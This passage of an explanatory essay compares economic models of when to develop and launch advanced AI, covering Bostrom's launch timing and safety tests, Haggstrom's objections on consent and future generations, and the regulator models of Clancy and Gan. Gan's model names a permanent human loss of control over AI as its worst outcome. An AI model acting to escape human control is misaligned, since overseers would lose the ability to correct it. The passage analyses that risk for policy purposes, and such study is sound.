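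Even a crude test like this is informative. If we ignore the safety work done between tests, the average estimate of the risk starts at 50%, then falls to about 20% if the AI passes once or rises to about 80% if it fails. The best plan is to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. Bostrom finds that testing always raises expected welfare, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by making the launch safer. He adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is the condition q represents in the formula for W.

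In many of his model's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after the AI is ready, because researchers can probably learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. The pause is possible only if developers can reliably stop between development and launch. If competition or theft would put the AI into use as soon as it existed, developing it quickly would only bring the launch forward.

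### Who and what the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that he leaves future generations for later work and that his paper does not support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks these disclaimers aren't enough, because a paper about existing people can still influence policymakers whose decisions would affect everyone who might ever live. He also thinks Bostrom misrepresents existing people, most of whom would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people alive today.

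The best waiting time changes greatly when the value people place on humanity's future after them is included. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, it falls by 10% a year, and humanity faces no other threat of extinction while it waits. If people value that future as much as a 1,400-year life of their own, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 17. If they value it ten times as much, the best wait is 39 years, and if a thousand times, 96 years. Maxipok, Bostrom's earlier rule, would favour waiting for as long as safety kept improving faster than other dangers accumulated. Most of the difference between that rule and his new paper therefore comes from whose lives each one counts.

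Haggstrom also argues that a launch would need consent from a solid majority of the world's people, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. This objection would hold even if Bostrom's calculations were correct, just as a surgeon who has correctly calculated that an operation will lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient. Bostrom's own analysis adds to the problem, since he finds that the best launch date is earlier for old, sick and poor people than for young and comfortable ones. No single date is best for everybody, and a majority vote would not by itself settle what the majority owes to the rest.

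The worst outcome in Bostrom's calculation is that everyone dies. Suppose instead that one failed launch in ten left people alive for 1,400 years in a condition three times as bad as ordinary life is good. The highest acceptable risk of failure in the choice between launching now and never launching would fall from 97% to 75%. If every failure led to that condition, it would fall to 24%. Even someone who cares only about people now living therefore has reason to be more cautious if a future worse than extinction is possible.

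### What does waiting buy?

Models of other delays make different assumptions about what people gain by waiting. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is desirable if it also lets people engineer deadly viruses sooner. Slower science could give people time to develop defences, perhaps with the help of AI, before terrorists have the weapons. But people would miss gains in health and income, which Clancy estimates to be large. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

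Clancy finds that if there were no danger to civilisation as a whole, faster science would be worthwhile unless the new dangers raised yearly mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points, well above the forecasts he considers most reliable. The risk of extinction makes the answer much less certain. He uses forecasts from a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a good record on short-term predictions) debated the risks. The specialists' forecasts imply an extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, faster science is not worthwhile in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

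Whether the future's value exceeds that threshold depends on the discount rate. At the 0.1% extinction hazard used earlier, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare without pure time preference but only 49 with a rate of 2%, so accelerating science is justified only at the 2% rate. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more before the risk of losing it outweighed the benefits of faster science.

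Faster growth can be safer than delay. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, so growth can shorten the dangerous period even though it makes each year of that period more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator of advanced AI who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot take the lead. An AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The regulator must set the rules before learning how much protection safety research provides.

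Gan illustrates the problem with judgements from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. By the end, the risk from the most advanced model is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company used all its computing power for safety, so the total would be about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, including the year's delay, so no rule can satisfy both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as in Gan's main estimate.

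The company can come close to that limit by doing only safety research for a year and then developing its models at the original pace. Computing power keeps growing during that year, so repeating the original development takes a much smaller share of the computing power and leaves more for safety. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

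If safety research achieved nothing, however, a slower pace could increase the total risk, because the company's existing models would remain dangerous while it worked more slowly on new ones. A rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety work would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan's figures show what one group's judgements imply and are not measurements. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%.

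In Gan's main model, waiting makes AI safer but doesn't help the regulator decide whether to proceed, because the rules are already fixed. Evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore be especially valuable before the regulator makes any promise. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the main estimate, the smallest loss to customers under a plan of this kind would be 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%.

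In other cases people can learn about a technology only by using it. Gan cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) and by Joshua Gans (2025) on adopting a technology while society learns about its harms. Suppose that a new technology is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 a year, and that only use will show which. A one-year trial with a tenth of the population has an expected loss of 0.5. People can then adopt the technology if it is safe and abandon it if it isn't, for an expected gain of 5 a year from then on. Here partial adoption has more option value than delay. But the trial works only because its harm is limited and reversible. It offers no protection against a technology that could kill everyone no matter where people first use it.

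| Model | What waiting provides | What waiting costs | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, with a fixed launch date | A safer AI | Ordinary deaths and postponed benefits | Everyone dies |
| Bostrom, with safety tests | A safer AI and evidence about whether to launch it | Ordinary deaths and postponed benefits | Everyone dies |
| Clancy | Time to prepare defences | Lost health and income | Civilisation ends |
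| Gan | Safety knowledge | Lost services and longer exposure to existing AI | Humans lose control of AI for ever |

Gan reports the chance of catastrophe separately from the loss to customers and gives no welfare value to a permanent loss of control. Such a loss could be worse than extinction, but that would not change the model's results. In a model like Clancy's, a future with negative expected value would reverse part of the argument, because the risk of ending civilisation would no longer count against faster science, though the deaths and suffering of people living at the time still would.

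### Delays that close other options

An official who wants to keep options open will usually favour delay, since people who wait can still act later. But the means of enforcing a delay may be hard to reverse. Bostrom warns that a ban on advanced AI might need a powerful system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. Developers might also accumulate enough computing power during a pause to make progress suddenly much faster afterwards.

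The policy formula shows how such side effects can cancel the benefit. Suppose acting now gives the starting values, so W is −22.5. A ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point because of other dangers, but people use the time to raise both p and q from 50% to 60%. W rises to about +10.7. If enforcing the delay instead created a regime that cut q to 30%, W would be about −21.4, and nearly all the gain would disappear.

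A delay can also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom describes people who decide "not today" each time the launch date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even if everyone's preferences were consistent. If the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, each new group would postpone the launch again, and the pause would become a permanent ban.

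He considers a pause by the leading developer less likely to have these effects, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. For the same reason, it may be too short. A government can impose a longer pause, but it must ensure that people can lift it in the future. An expiry date would help, as long as people could renew the pause if systems were still failing the safety tests.
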